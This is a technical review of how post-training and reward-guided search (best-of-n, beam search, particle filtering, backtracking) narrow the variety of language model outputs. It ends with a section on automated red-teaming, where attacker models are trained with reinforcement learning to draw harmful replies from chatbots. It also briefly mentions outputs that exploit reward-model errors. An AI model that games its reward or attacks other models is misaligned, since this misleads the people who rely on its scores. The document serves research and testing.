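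Text embeddings can understate how much the variety of a model's programs shrinks. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, Karouzos and colleagues also compared the syntax trees of correct programs, which represent the structure of code regardless of variable names. The mean distance between trees was 0.93 for the base model and 0.59 for Think.

Variety among correct answers also affected how much a model gained from voting, which takes the most frequent of sixteen answers as the final one. The Think model without its reasoning and an RL-Zero model trained on mathematics each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on a single attempt. The RL-Zero model had twice as much variety among its correct answers, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 points for Think.

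### Does the 93% contradict the theory?

Reinforcement learning reduced diversity by only 7% in the RL-Zero models, which had changed little from the base model on most tasks and so had little chance to collapse. They solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems, compared with 56% for the base model, and a judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. The small loss is consistent with the theory that reward optimization collapses a policy by design, because the theory describes the policy that training approaches but gives little indication of how far a particular run will get.

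The models also changed on some tasks in ways the average doesn't show. On Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, a judge preferred the answers of the RL-Zero model trained with general rewards to the base model's 77% of the time. The RL-Zero model's answers were about half as far apart on average as the base model's (0.155 against 0.319). Another RL-Zero model, trained longer on code, raised its success rate on HumanEval from under 20% to about 66%. The distance among all its answers rose slightly, but the distance among correct answers fell from 0.123 to 0.071. The comparison of correct answers is inexact because the base model solved fewer problems, so its correct answers came from a different set of problems.

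The RL-Zero model trained to follow instructions is an exception. Its success rate on IFEval rose from 45% to 60%, and its correct answers became more varied, with the distance among them rising from 0.333 to 0.371. Averaged over all 15 tasks, it retained 99% of the base model's variety, compared with 88% for the code model trained for fewer steps. The instruction-following model may have kept its variety because its reward checked only the format of an answer and did not constrain the content.

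Training length does not explain the 93% in any simple way. Karouzos and colleagues give no step counts, but they include two versions of the code model, one trained for longer. On the eight tasks outside reasoning and programming, their figures imply that the longer-trained version kept about 93% of the base model's variety and the other about 83%. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, part of an online textbook, shows a similar run on the older Olmo 2, also without a KL penalty. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the policy's divergence from the reference model rose and then fluctuated, so more training doesn't always move a policy further from its starting point.

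Sampling settings matter less. The study used a temperature of 0.6 instead of the base model's recommended 1.0, which lowered that model's distance by 11% on average. The researchers did not repeat the test on the trained models, so the 93% might differ somewhat at a higher temperature. Still, an 11% change is far too small to explain the gap between RL-Zero and the other two lines.

On GSM8K, the distance among RL-Zero's correct answers alone was still between 81% and 101% of the base model's, so wrong answers were not inflating its score. However, embeddings may miss differences in method, and sixteen samples can miss a method that has become rare but has not disappeared. The 93% figure is good evidence that reinforcement learning in these amounts leaves most outputs much as they were, but weak evidence about what would happen if training continued until the model was as capable as Think.

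### Solving more problems, or the same problems more reliably

Loss of diversity in reasoning models can also be tested with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. At large k, it falls when a model loses rare routes to a correct answer. Yue and colleagues used this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They reported that base models overtook their RL-trained versions when both had many attempts, and concluded that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had not extended reasoning beyond what the base model could already do.

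*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* reproduces the decline but disputes the conclusion. In its experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B made 20 training passes through a set of mathematics problems, sampling eight answers per problem. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Over the whole run, the share of training problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3%, but the model stopped solving others that it had solved only occasionally.

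The paper objects that a falling total can hide gains. Early in training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. Some of these changes would occur even if training had no effect. If a model's success rate on a problem stays at one in a thousand, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so the problem can easily look impossible in one test and solvable in the next.

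The same paper gives stronger evidence from an experiment in which the researchers updated the model only on problems for which all eight sampled answers were wrong. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. These updates had no correct answers to reinforce, so they must have worked by making the sampled wrong answers less likely. Training only on problems with higher success rates produced progressively larger declines in pass@256. Reinforcement learning can thus widen the set of problems a model solves, but the standard choice of training problems hinders this.

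The Olmo 3 results show how much the conclusion depends on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. On algebra problems, the final Think and Instruct models had a pass@16 of 78.8% and 81.2%, both above the base model's 75.6%. The stages after SFT contributed little to this gain. Between the end of SFT and the final model, Instruct's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 56.2% to 70.8%, while its pass@16 fell from 83.2% to 81.2%. Preference training and reinforcement learning made the model much more reliable without increasing the number of problems it could solve in 16 attempts.

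### Sameness that was already in the base model

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that SFT only brings out the favoured outputs and does not create them. They first took four models from the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 families and sampled 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended questions. After SFT, the average similarity between responses was already above 0.7 for most questions, and DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only modestly. The questions with the most uniform answers after SFT also tended to have the most uniform answers after the later stages, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99.

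A similarity of 0.7 is not strong evidence of collapse by itself, since Schaeffer and colleagues found similarities of about 0.7 between answers that expressed different ideas. The experiments on metaphors are more informative. Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the 30 metaphors was about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images that usually go with them. The resulting model still favoured a particular image for four of the five topics.

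They then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the image the model already used most often, that image appeared in 48–92% of later outputs, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1–12%. The model did not adopt food metaphors at all. After training on a comparison of time to a sandwich, it still compared time to a river in 48% of outputs.

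Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but cannot introduce it. In their own follow-up, however, five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor were enough to teach it to a model, which weakens the claim that SFT cannot introduce convergence. Seven copies are less than 1% of the training set, and commercial training data may well repeat an idea that often.

A prompt can make a base model's outputs similarly uniform without any further training. When the prompt only introduced a metaphor about time, Llama 3.1 gave varied completions, including a rubber band and a worm. When "Sure! Happy to help." came before the same prompt, it compared time to a river in 87% of its outputs. With the same opening, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 called time a thief in 85% and 76% of their outputs, respectively.

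These results suggest that a base model's variety comes partly from the many kinds of text it can continue, and that a helpful assistant's replies are among the less varied kinds even before post-training. Post-training makes such replies the default. This idea also fits an odd result in the 2022 post, where text-davinci-002 spread its choices more evenly than davinci did when the prompt looked like a Python session printing a random number.

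Sameness in a base model may not come from human writing, because recent training corpora can contain text from earlier chatbots. Fortier and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge, but they did not analyse the pretraining data, and their detailed tests cover only one task. The most common image also sometimes changed between the base model and the final assistant, so later training affects which mode dominates.

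### Raters' preference for familiar text

One cause of narrowing is specific to preference training. *Verbalized Sampling* identifies a "typicality bias" in human preference data, meaning that raters systematically favour text that feels familiar. The paper links this bias to established findings in cognitive psychology and reports evidence of it in preference datasets.

Even a slight bias can have a large effect. Suppose that, besides its ordinary reward R(y), an answer earns α log π_ref(y), so that answers more probable under the reference model score higher. Putting this into the KL-regularized optimum gives

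π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(R(y)/β).

If two answers are equally good but one is five times as likely as the other before training, the optimum without the bias keeps the ratio at 5 to 1 for any β. With the bias, if α and β are both 0.1, the exponent on π_ref is 2 and the ratio becomes 25 to 1. If β falls to 0.01, the exponent is 11 and the ratio is nearly 49 million to one. Weakening the KL penalty normally gives a policy more freedom to move away from its reference model, but here it amplifies the differences in probability already present in the reference model.

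Typicality bias cannot explain the diversity lost during SFT, when the model is not yet learning from preferences. It also has no direct role in training on verifiable rewards, where a check assigns the score. Its importance should therefore depend on how much variety is left when preference training begins. Think had little left at that point, while Instruct had considerably more.

The paper's remedy is a prompting method that needs no further training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and their probabilities instead of asking for one joke. In creative writing, the method increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over direct prompting, and more capable models tended to benefit more. The paper reports no loss of safety or factual accuracy.

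When asked for one joke, a collapsed model gives the most typical answer almost every time. If it is asked for a list of five, the same preference for typical text favours variety, because a typical list contains five different jokes. The model can also see what it has already written and avoid repeating it. If the model states a probability for each joke, those probabilities may not match how often it would really produce each one, so a developer who needs representative samples would have to check them.

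The gain from changing the prompt shows that training had not erased all the missing modes. This qualifies the conclusion of Karouzos and colleagues that developers cannot solve the problem at inference time alone. They tested whether removing the reasoning restored variety, but did not ask the model for several answers at once.

### Taking another perspective on request

Loss of diversity matters more when the answers express points of view. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, the final Think and Instruct models each kept 22% of the base model's embedding distance. Karouzos and colleagues also applied a classifier that scores a set of answers above 1 when they contradict one another more than they agree. The base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's answers were closer in meaning than the base model's but still sometimes conflicted, and the researchers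 could not tell whether the conflicts reflected real differences of opinion or incoherence.

A narrow default would matter less if users could override it. A model that recommends meat dishes by default is still useful to a vegan if it changes its recommendations when asked. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) therefore measured separately which view a model takes when the prompt specifies none and how well it adopts a view when instructed to. They call the latter steerability.

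Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable options, each reflecting one end of a cultural value such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model towards each end and tested both on questions held out of training, including all those about work and family. They trained GPT-4.1 mini with SFT and DPO, Llama 3.1 with SFT and RLHF, and Gemma 4 with SFT. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the matching option under both instructions, one for each end of the value, so a model that always gave its trained answer would score zero.

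Under SFT, the model's default shifted almost completely to the trained side early in the first pass through the data. Steerability started high and declined during training. It also declined under RLHF and DPO, and the decline at a given number of steps was worse when the KL penalty was weaker. The decline extended to topics not covered in training. When steering failed, the model picked the trained side's option whichever view it was prompted to take.

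Steering might fail because the model cannot identify which option fits the requested view, or because it can but does not follow the instruction. Dierking and colleagues tested this by asking the model to identify the option that expressed a given view. The model also chose the wrong option on most questions where steering had failed, and outright refusal to follow the instruction accounted for only a small share of the failures.

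Steerability declined later when models answered in their own words than when they answered multiple-choice questions, and some models that no longer chose the opposing option could still argue for it. A multiple-choice test can therefore overstate how much of a perspective a model has lost. With enough training, however, the written arguments also deteriorated.

These experiments were deliberately one-sided. In most runs, every training example favoured the same end of a value, whereas commercial post-training mixes many objectives. The experiments show that training a model towards one view can damage its access to the opposite view, but they don't measure how much this has happened in deployed models.

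The damage was also largely reversible. Dierking and colleagues took the final Llama 3.1 models, whose steerability was close to zero, and briefly trained them to identify which option matched each view. Steerability rose above 90% on held-out questions, and the models mostly kept their trained defaults. Because the identification prompts closely resembled the steering prompts, some of the recovery may have come from practice with similar wording. The experiment therefore does not prove that the models originally failed because they had lost the ability to recognize which option matched a view.

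## Search guided by a reward model

A search guided by a reward model leaves the generator unchanged, but it can still return the same few modes again and again.

### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest such search, best-of-n sampling, draws n complete answers, scores each with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, treat the whole procedure as a new policy. If no two answers have the same score, this policy returns answer y with probability

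π⁽ⁿ⁾(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ,

where F(y) is the chance that a single sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The first term is the probability that no sample beats y, and the second removes the cases in which y never came up.

In the earlier example, the model produces outputs A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the reward model scores them 1.001, 0.9 and 1.0, a search with n = 16 returns C only when the samples contain at least one C and no A. The probability of this is 0.5¹⁶ − 0.4¹⁶, or about 1.5 in 100,000. The search uses only the ranking, so a gap of 0.001 between A and C has the same effect as a gap of 0.1. At the optimum of training with a KL penalty of β = 0.01, the 0.001 gap would multiply the ratio of A's probability to C's by only about 1.1. If A and C tie exactly and the search breaks ties at random, A stays five times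 as likely as C.

Researchers usually measure how far best-of-n moves from the sampling model by the KL divergence, which they calculate as log n − (n − 1)/n. If all possible answers are ranked on a scale from 0 to 1 so that the rank u of a random sample is uniform, the highest of n ranks has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) over the winning answers, and the average of log u for a winner is −1/n, which gives the formula. For n = 16, the divergence is about 1.84 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

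Many papers treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. In their example, a model produces two outputs equally often and the reward model scores one higher. Best-of-16 returns the other output only once in 65,536 runs on average, but the divergence never exceeds log 2, as with the two equally common jokes earlier. The formula is nearly exact when every individual output is improbable, as with long texts, because the sixteen samples then almost never include duplicates.

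For long texts, however, the figure doesn't measure whether modes are lost. Suppose that half of a model's texts belong to each of two modes. If the scores are unrelated to the mode, best-of-16 returns both modes equally often. If every text in one mode outscores every text in the other, it returns the lower-scoring mode only once in 65,536 runs. The divergence is about 1.84 in both cases. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − log n for the forward divergence, which is also the same in both cases, at about 12.2.

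### Why a larger n favours the reward model's errors

Even with a perfect reward model, each extra sample tends to improve the result less than the one before. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that when rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of N samples scores on average at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. This limit is 2.4 for 16 samples and 3.3 for 256.

With an imperfect reward model, best-of-N can select an answer because it is good or because its score is too high. Drawing more answers makes large overestimates more likely. A reward model that is accurate on typical samples may therefore be inaccurate on the ones that best-of-N selects, as *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that a larger N can make it easier to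 find outputs that exploit the reward model's errors.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when this happens for problems with checkable answers. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest score among the correct answers exceeds the highest score among the wrong ones. Suppose both sets of scores are normally distributed, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. Going from one sample to two helps whenever correct answers have the higher mean. As n grows, though, the maximum depends increasingly on the spread of the scores, so wrong answers eventually win if their scores vary more. The two maxima are roughly equal at

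n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

For example, suppose correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.4. The crossover comes at about 23 samples. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.2 instead, the crossover comes at about 270,000. The formula is a rough approximation that leaves out how often the model answers correctly, but it shows that the safe number of samples depends strongly on the spread of wrong answers' scores, which the reward model's average accuracy does not capture.

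Yano and colleagues turn the formula into a stopping rule that doesn't require known correct answers. The rule fits two normal distributions to the scores of the sampled answers, treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers, and stops the search early if the estimated crossover is near. It can't help on problems where the reward model gives wrong answers higher scores on average, because the rule would swap the two groups.

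Another safeguard is to add up the scores of all samples that reach the same final answer, so that one overrated sample is less likely to determine the result. In Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models*, Beeching, Tunstall and Rush (2024) found that on mathematics problems this consistently beat picking the highest-scoring sample, especially with many samples. It improves accuracy but reduces variety somewhat, because it favours answers that the model already gives often.

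### Beam search and the step that takes over

A process reward model scores partial solutions, so a search can drop weak ones before they are complete. Beam search does this after every step. With a budget of 16, for example, the model first writes 16 opening steps. The process reward model scores them and the search keeps the best four. The model then writes four next steps for each of these, which makes 16 candidates again, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete.

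The Hugging Face team ran beam search with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Beam search with a budget of 4 matched the accuracy of best-of-16, and with a budget of 16 it matched best-of-256. But on the easier problems it did worse than best-of-n and even a simple majority vote, particularly at large budgets. The search trees suggested that this was because the whole tree collapsed onto one solution when a single step in it received a high score. In the example with sixteen candidates, this can happen by the second round, because all four survivors may be continuations of the same opening step.

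The team's remedy, Diverse Verifier Tree Search, divides the budget into independent subtrees. The same settings give four subtrees of four candidates each, and each subtree keeps only its own best step. A high score in one subtree can no longer displace candidates in another. Only one line of reasoning survives each round within a subtree, so all the variety comes from having several subtrees. Two subtrees can still start with the same idea, because the same model generates both.

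Independent subtrees gave better results than beam search at large budgets, mainly on easy and medium problems, but beam search remained better at small budgets. This is probably because a small budget allows few subtrees, and a subtree that starts badly still uses its full share. With a budget of 4 and four continuations per step, there is only one subtree, so the two methods are identical.

### Verifiers that discard every valid path

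In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling, which generates complete solutions without pruning. They used two 7-billion-parameter models and two kinds of verifier, their term for the model that scores partial solutions. One was a process reward model and the other a value model, which estimated the chance of reaching a correct answer. They counted a problem as solved if at least one final solution was correct.

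Search outperformed repeated sampling at first but fell behind as both produced more solutions. On GSM8K, search with the process reward model solved over 20 percentage points more problems than repeated sampling when each produced one solution. It had fallen behind by the time each produced 16, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On the harder MATH problems, search trailed at 32 solutions by about 20 points with the value model and nearly 30 with the process reward model. Search also used more computation in these comparisons, because it generated eight candidates at every step for each path it kept.

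These results seem to conflict with Hugging Face's finding that beam search with a budget of 16 could match best-of-256, largely because the teams measured different things. Hugging Face scored only the answer that the reward model finally chose, so best-of-n gained nothing from a correct solution that the reward model failed to pick. Yu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any solution in the final set was correct. Search can therefore improve the chosen answer while leaving fewer problems with a correct solution anywhere in the set. Yu and colleagues' measure matters when a reliable checker, such as a proof checker, is available at the end, or when people want to compare alternatives.

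Yu and colleagues examined why search with the value model failed. They completed each partial solution several times and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the generating model had produced valid partial solutions, but at some step the value model ranked them all too low, so the search discarded them. In the rest, the generating model had not written a valid step. This test can count a weak partial solution as valid because a completion reached the right answer by luck, and it can miss a promising one because four to sixteen completions may all fail.

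Search discarded valid paths most often when few of the candidates were valid. For one of the models, again with the value model, the deficit at 32 solutions grew from 3 points on the easiest level of MATH to 24 on the hardest. It reached 33 points on the hardest level when the training data contained no problems that difficult. Search should help most on such problems, because correct solutions are so rare that repeated sampling needs many attempts to find one.

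Yu and colleagues reduced the errors by choosing survivors partly at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be drawn, instead of keeping only the top scorers. This increased the share of selections that kept a valid path by about 2 percentage points on GSM8K and by up to 12 on problems unlike the training data. On the harder sets, draws that barely depended on the scores generally did better than draws that depended on them strongly. The experiment measured individual selections, so it doesn't show how many more problems a complete search would solve. Larger verifiers, which the study did not test, might also make fewer of these errors.

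### Particle filtering

Particle filtering uses random selection to guide the search. It maintains a set of partial solutions, called particles. In each round, the model extends every particle by one step, and the process reward model gives each a score r. The score becomes a weight proportional to exp(r), much like the exponential factor in the optimum of KL-penalised training. The search then resamples by randomly drawing a new set of particles from the old one in proportion to their weights, so particles with high weights are copied several times and those with low weights often disappear.

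The effective sample size describes how evenly the weights are spread. If the weights wᵢ add up to one, it is

ESS = 1 / Σ wᵢ²,

the number of equally weighted particles to which the set is equivalent. Four particles with weights of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 have squared weights that sum to 0.73, so they are worth only about 1.37 particles. If the search makes four independent draws from this set, there is a 52% chance that all four will be copies of the first particle. Statisticians call the resulting loss of variety particle impoverishment.

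In the limit of infinitely many particles, the method samples correctly from the distribution that the weights define. Searches with language models typically use a few dozen particles at most, and *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) notes that few guarantees have been proved for finite numbers of particles.

Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, trace particle impoverishment in mathematical reasoning to overconfident early scores. It is hard to tell from the first steps of a solution whether it will succeed, so early scores should be low and similar. When the researchers cut solutions off after 1,000 tokens and estimated how often each would end correctly, the process reward model's scores were consistently too high. They also differed too much between particles, and resampling permanently discarded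 particles because of these unreliable differences. Overestimating every score by the same amount would have done no harm, because the common factor cancels when the weights are normalised.

Their remedy, entropic annealing, flattens the weights when diversity falls. It divides every score by a temperature of

(N / ESS) × (1 − t/T),

where N is the number of particles, t the current step and T the total number of steps. At the start of a search, the four particles above would get a temperature of 2.92. Their weights would change to about 0.47 and three times 0.18, and the effective sample size would rise from 1.37 to 3.2. The method acts only in the first half of the search and only when the effective sample size is at most half of N. Under these conditions the temperature never falls below 1, so the adjustment never sharpens the weights. An optional extension writes one further step for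 each particle and uses its score to adjust the weights before resampling, at the cost of extra computation.

On MATH500, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 66.4% with entropic annealing, compared with 60.2% with ordinary particle filtering and 62.5% with beam search. The test used only 128 of the 500 problems, so the gain over particle filtering was eight more correct answers. The 7-billion-parameter model answered one more correctly. Results on AIME, a harder competition, varied with the year and the settings. Averaged over budgets from 2 to 32 particles, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 19.8% to 25.1% on the 2025 problems but fell from 21.6% to 21.0% on the 2024 problems.

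Giannone and colleagues state that the advantage is greatest with few particles and shrinks as more are added. In their own AIME averages for the two Qwen2.5 models, however, the gains are larger when the larger budgets get more weight, which suggests the opposite. All the budgets were fairly small, so the advantage may still disappear with hundreds of particles. The researchers also acknowledge that flatter weights cannot correct a reward model that is consistently wrong.

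### Balanced weights can hide copies

After ordinary resampling, all particles receive equal weights, so the effective sample size returns to its maximum even if every particle is a copy of the same one. In *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling*, Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) therefore also counted the distinct complete solutions that remained at the end. On MATH500 with 32 particles, an average of 13.0 remained. The weights in this search came from the language model's own probabilities, so particle impoverishment can occur without a reward model.

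Ahmadi and colleagues replaced the resampling rule with Chopthin, an existing method that lets particles keep unequal weights as long as the largest is no more than a fixed multiple of the smallest, about 5.8 in their experiments. Chopthin splits very heavy particles, leaves medium ones alone and removes light ones at random, though less often than the standard rule does. In the four-particle example, each light particle has about a 45% chance of being kept under Chopthin, compared with 20% under the standard rule in their comparison.

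Chopthin raised the number of distinct solutions from 13.0 to 15.2. In 13 of 15 comparisons across three models and five benchmarks, the final set contained a correct answer more often with chopthin. When the search picked its answer at random according to weight, accuracy did not reliably improve, because the extra solutions chopthin kept usually had low weights. Accuracy improved more consistently when the search removed duplicates and took a vote among the distinct solutions, so a search that preserves variety also needs a final selection rule that uses it.

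### Returning to earlier branches

Best-of-n completes every sample before comparing them. Beam search and particle filtering discard partial solutions along the way, starting with the first steps, where scores are least informative, and they can't recover a discarded branch if the surviving one turns out to be wrong. The risk of losing every valid path grows with the length of the solution. If each selection has a 95% chance of keeping at least one valid path, and these chances are independent, twenty selections in a row succeed only 36% of the time.

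Errors too small to eliminate a branch can also accumulate. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a search should produce all sequences of the letters a and b equally often, but the verifier slightly overrates every sequence that ends in a. With an overestimate of 10%, the search chooses a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 400 letters, this shifts the average number of a's by about one standard deviation. Over 10,000 letters, the same error at each step shifts it by nearly five standard deviations, and the search almost never produces the balanced sequences that should be typical.

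From any partial solution, the VGB algorithm randomly either adds a possible next step or undoes the last one. Both probabilities depend on the verifier's scores, so the search enters an overrated branch more often but is also more likely to back out of it. If the final check on complete solutions is exact and the errors in earlier scores stay within a fixed limit, the distribution of finished solutions approaches the correct one.

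This guarantee requires a lot of computation. The number of operations grows roughly with the cube of the solution's length, though according to the paper a modification could reduce this to the square. A forward-only search needs a number proportional to the length. In a small bracket-matching task, no tested setting of two forward-only methods beat VGB on both accuracy and the number of different correct answers. When a language model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the desired range of lengths better, but the share of distinct outputs was practically the same as without backtracking (37.4% against 37.0%).

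Later methods try to reduce the computation that backtracking requires. According to Ahmadi and colleagues, one particle-based method from 2026 returns earlier partial solutions to the pool of candidates, much as some evolutionary searches keep an archive. *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps a tree of partial solutions but limits the number at each depth. Each new score updates the average score of every step that led to it, so a branch whose later steps score poorly loses priority and the search can turn to another.

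In this design, once the tree is full at some depth, the search can no longer go back and branch from any shallower step. An optional rule called prefix deletion reopens those steps. Whenever the search completes a solution, it removes the other partial solutions that share its opening, which makes room for different ones.

With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a target of 16 complete answers, the full method averaged 45.7% on four benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logic, compared with 40.7% for beam search, and generated about 38% fewer tokens. Xu and colleagues credit the gain mainly to the width-limited tree with backtracking, but their component tests support this only for efficiency. The tree alone reached 41.7% with fewer than half of beam search's tokens. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from prefix deletion, which forces the search to try different openings and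 raised the average to 44.9%.

The paper also reports that 59 of 60 successful runs on AIME 2024 backtracked at least once. This kind of search routinely switches between branches, so the figure does not show that the runs needed to backtrack. The ten runs that completed a wrong answer before finding the right one are stronger evidence that backtracking was needed.

Backtracking still depends on the scores used to decide when to turn back. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a specialised process reward model, the method averaged 62.4% on a different set of benchmarks, against 56.9% for beam search. When the Llama model scored its own steps instead, the averages fell to 45.1% for the method and 42.5% for beam search.

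## Automated red-teaming

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) automated this for chatbots. An attacker model writes test prompts, the target model answers, and a judge (a classifier or another language model) decides whether each answer is harmful. Developers can stop there and read the failures, or use reinforcement learning to train the attacker on its successes and repeat the process. If the attacker stops trying an approach during this training, it may not try it again.

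### Why one repeated success is worth little

A tester wants a list of distinct faults to fix. Suppose a target has ten faults. Attacker A succeeds in 90% of its attempts, always through the same fault, while attacker B succeeds in 4%, spread evenly over all ten. After a thousand attempts, A has about 900 successes but has found only one fault. B has about 40 successes and a 98% chance of having found any given fault. Judged by success rate, A still looks more than twenty times better.

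Developers often train the target on the successful attempts too, and training on 900 versions of one attempt teaches it little about the other nine faults. The 900 successes are also weak evidence for the one fault, because they are all false alarms if the judge misreads the answers to that kind of prompt. A narrow set of tests can also give overseers unjustified confidence in behavior the tests did not cover.

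### Success rises and variety falls

Perez and colleagues tested a chatbot with 280 billion parameters for offensive replies. Before any training, their attacker model wrote 500,000 questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. Reinforcement learning with the weakest of three KL penalties raised this to over 40%, but 78% of the attacker's questions contained the same word. With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as varied and as successful as those of paid human testers. No method was best for both variety and success, so the researchers suggested using some methods for coverage and others for difficult cases.

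Other researchers added a reward for novelty in 2024, but attackers trained without one still lose variety. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a target in alternation with GRPO and found that the attacker settled on a narrow set of approaches. In a separate comparison with a fixed target, they tried two ways of keeping the attacker's token choices more random. An entropy bonus raised token entropy from 1.02 to 1.60, but mean embedding distance rose only from 0.30 to 0.34, and success fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. When the researchers read the attempts, they found that the bonus had mainly changed surface features. The other method left both variety and success almost unchanged.

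### Three runs that lost over a third of their spread

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) set out to reproduce this narrowing under rules fixed in advance. In each iteration, a 14-billion-parameter attacker wrote 16 attempts for each of 96 harmful behaviours. A smaller target model answered, and a classifier scored each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure, which served as the attacker's reward. After every two attacker updates, Tava trained the target to refuse the attempts that had worked while still answering harmless requests. Each of the three runs had 24 attacker updates and 12 target updates.

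The main measure, attack diversity retention, uses 26 behaviours that Tava kept out of training. The attacker writes eight attempts at each behaviour. Retention is the mean embedding distance between attempts at the same behaviour, summed over all the behaviours and divided by the same sum for the untrained attacker. A value of 0.75 means that the attacker has lost a quarter of its original diversity. Because the measure compares only attempts at the same behaviour, an attacker can't score well merely by covering many topics.

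At the final checks, the three runs had kept 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 of the original spread. Over the same period, the share of behaviours where the first attempt succeeded rose from 4% or less to 85%, 58% and 77%. Tava measured success against the original target, so the improvement does not depend on how well the trained target resisted attacks.

Variety rose early in two of the three runs before it fell. Retention reached 1.41 after the first update in one run and 1.66 after the second update in the other, and no run fell below 0.75 until about the tenth. A team that stopped after a few updates would have reported a gain in variety in those two runs.

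Part of the later fall occurred because the attempts got longer. Longer texts tended to have more similar embeddings even before training, and by the end the average attempt was 1.16 to 2.07 times as long as at the start. When Tava compared only attempts of similar length, retention rose to between 0.68 and 0.72. That is still a clear loss, but it is no longer certain to exceed a quarter.

Tava also sorted the successful attempts automatically into seven broad kinds. Across the three runs combined, one kind grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. In the third run, that kind made up only 32% at the end and three other kinds had substantial shares, yet the run lost as much spread as the other two. Attempts can therefore become more alike within each kind while the mix of kinds stays fairly even, and a tester who only counted kinds would miss this loss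 of spread.

The confidence intervals are somewhat optimistic, because Tava stopped training after seeing that retention had fallen below the 0.75 threshold in all three runs. The final checks also reused the 26 behaviours from the earlier checks.

### Six possible causes

Tava's follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), compares three versions of the experiment that started from the same models and random seed. The first trained the target as before, the second kept it frozen, and the third trained it but halved the attacker's learning rate. The table gives retention and the share of attempts that succeeded against the original target.

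| | Retention, iteration 12 | Retention, iteration 24 | Success, iteration 12 | Success, iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trained target | 0.89 | 0.55 | 50% | 84% |
| Frozen target | 0.50 | 0.52 | 61% | 67% |
| Half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.71 | 16% | 53% |

The study considers six explanations: the target's adaptation, a lasting advantage of some attempts over others, the success-only reward, a cap on the number of training examples, a few oversized updates, and a fault in the measurement.

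The attacker facing a frozen target narrowed before the one facing a target that was learning to refuse. A learning target could in principle narrow an attacker by leaving it fewer attempts that still work, but if that were the cause here, the attacker facing the frozen target should have kept more variety.

The cap on training examples had almost no effect on their variety. Each update used at most 512 attempts, drawn at random from the 1,170 to 1,490 that were eligible, and the chosen attempts were practically as varied as all the attempts for the same behaviours.

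Oversized updates are also unlikely to be the main cause, since the version with half the learning rate made only small updates and still lost 29.5% of its spread. Oversized updates may have made the frozen-target version start narrowing earlier, because its first two updates moved the attacker very far from the base model.

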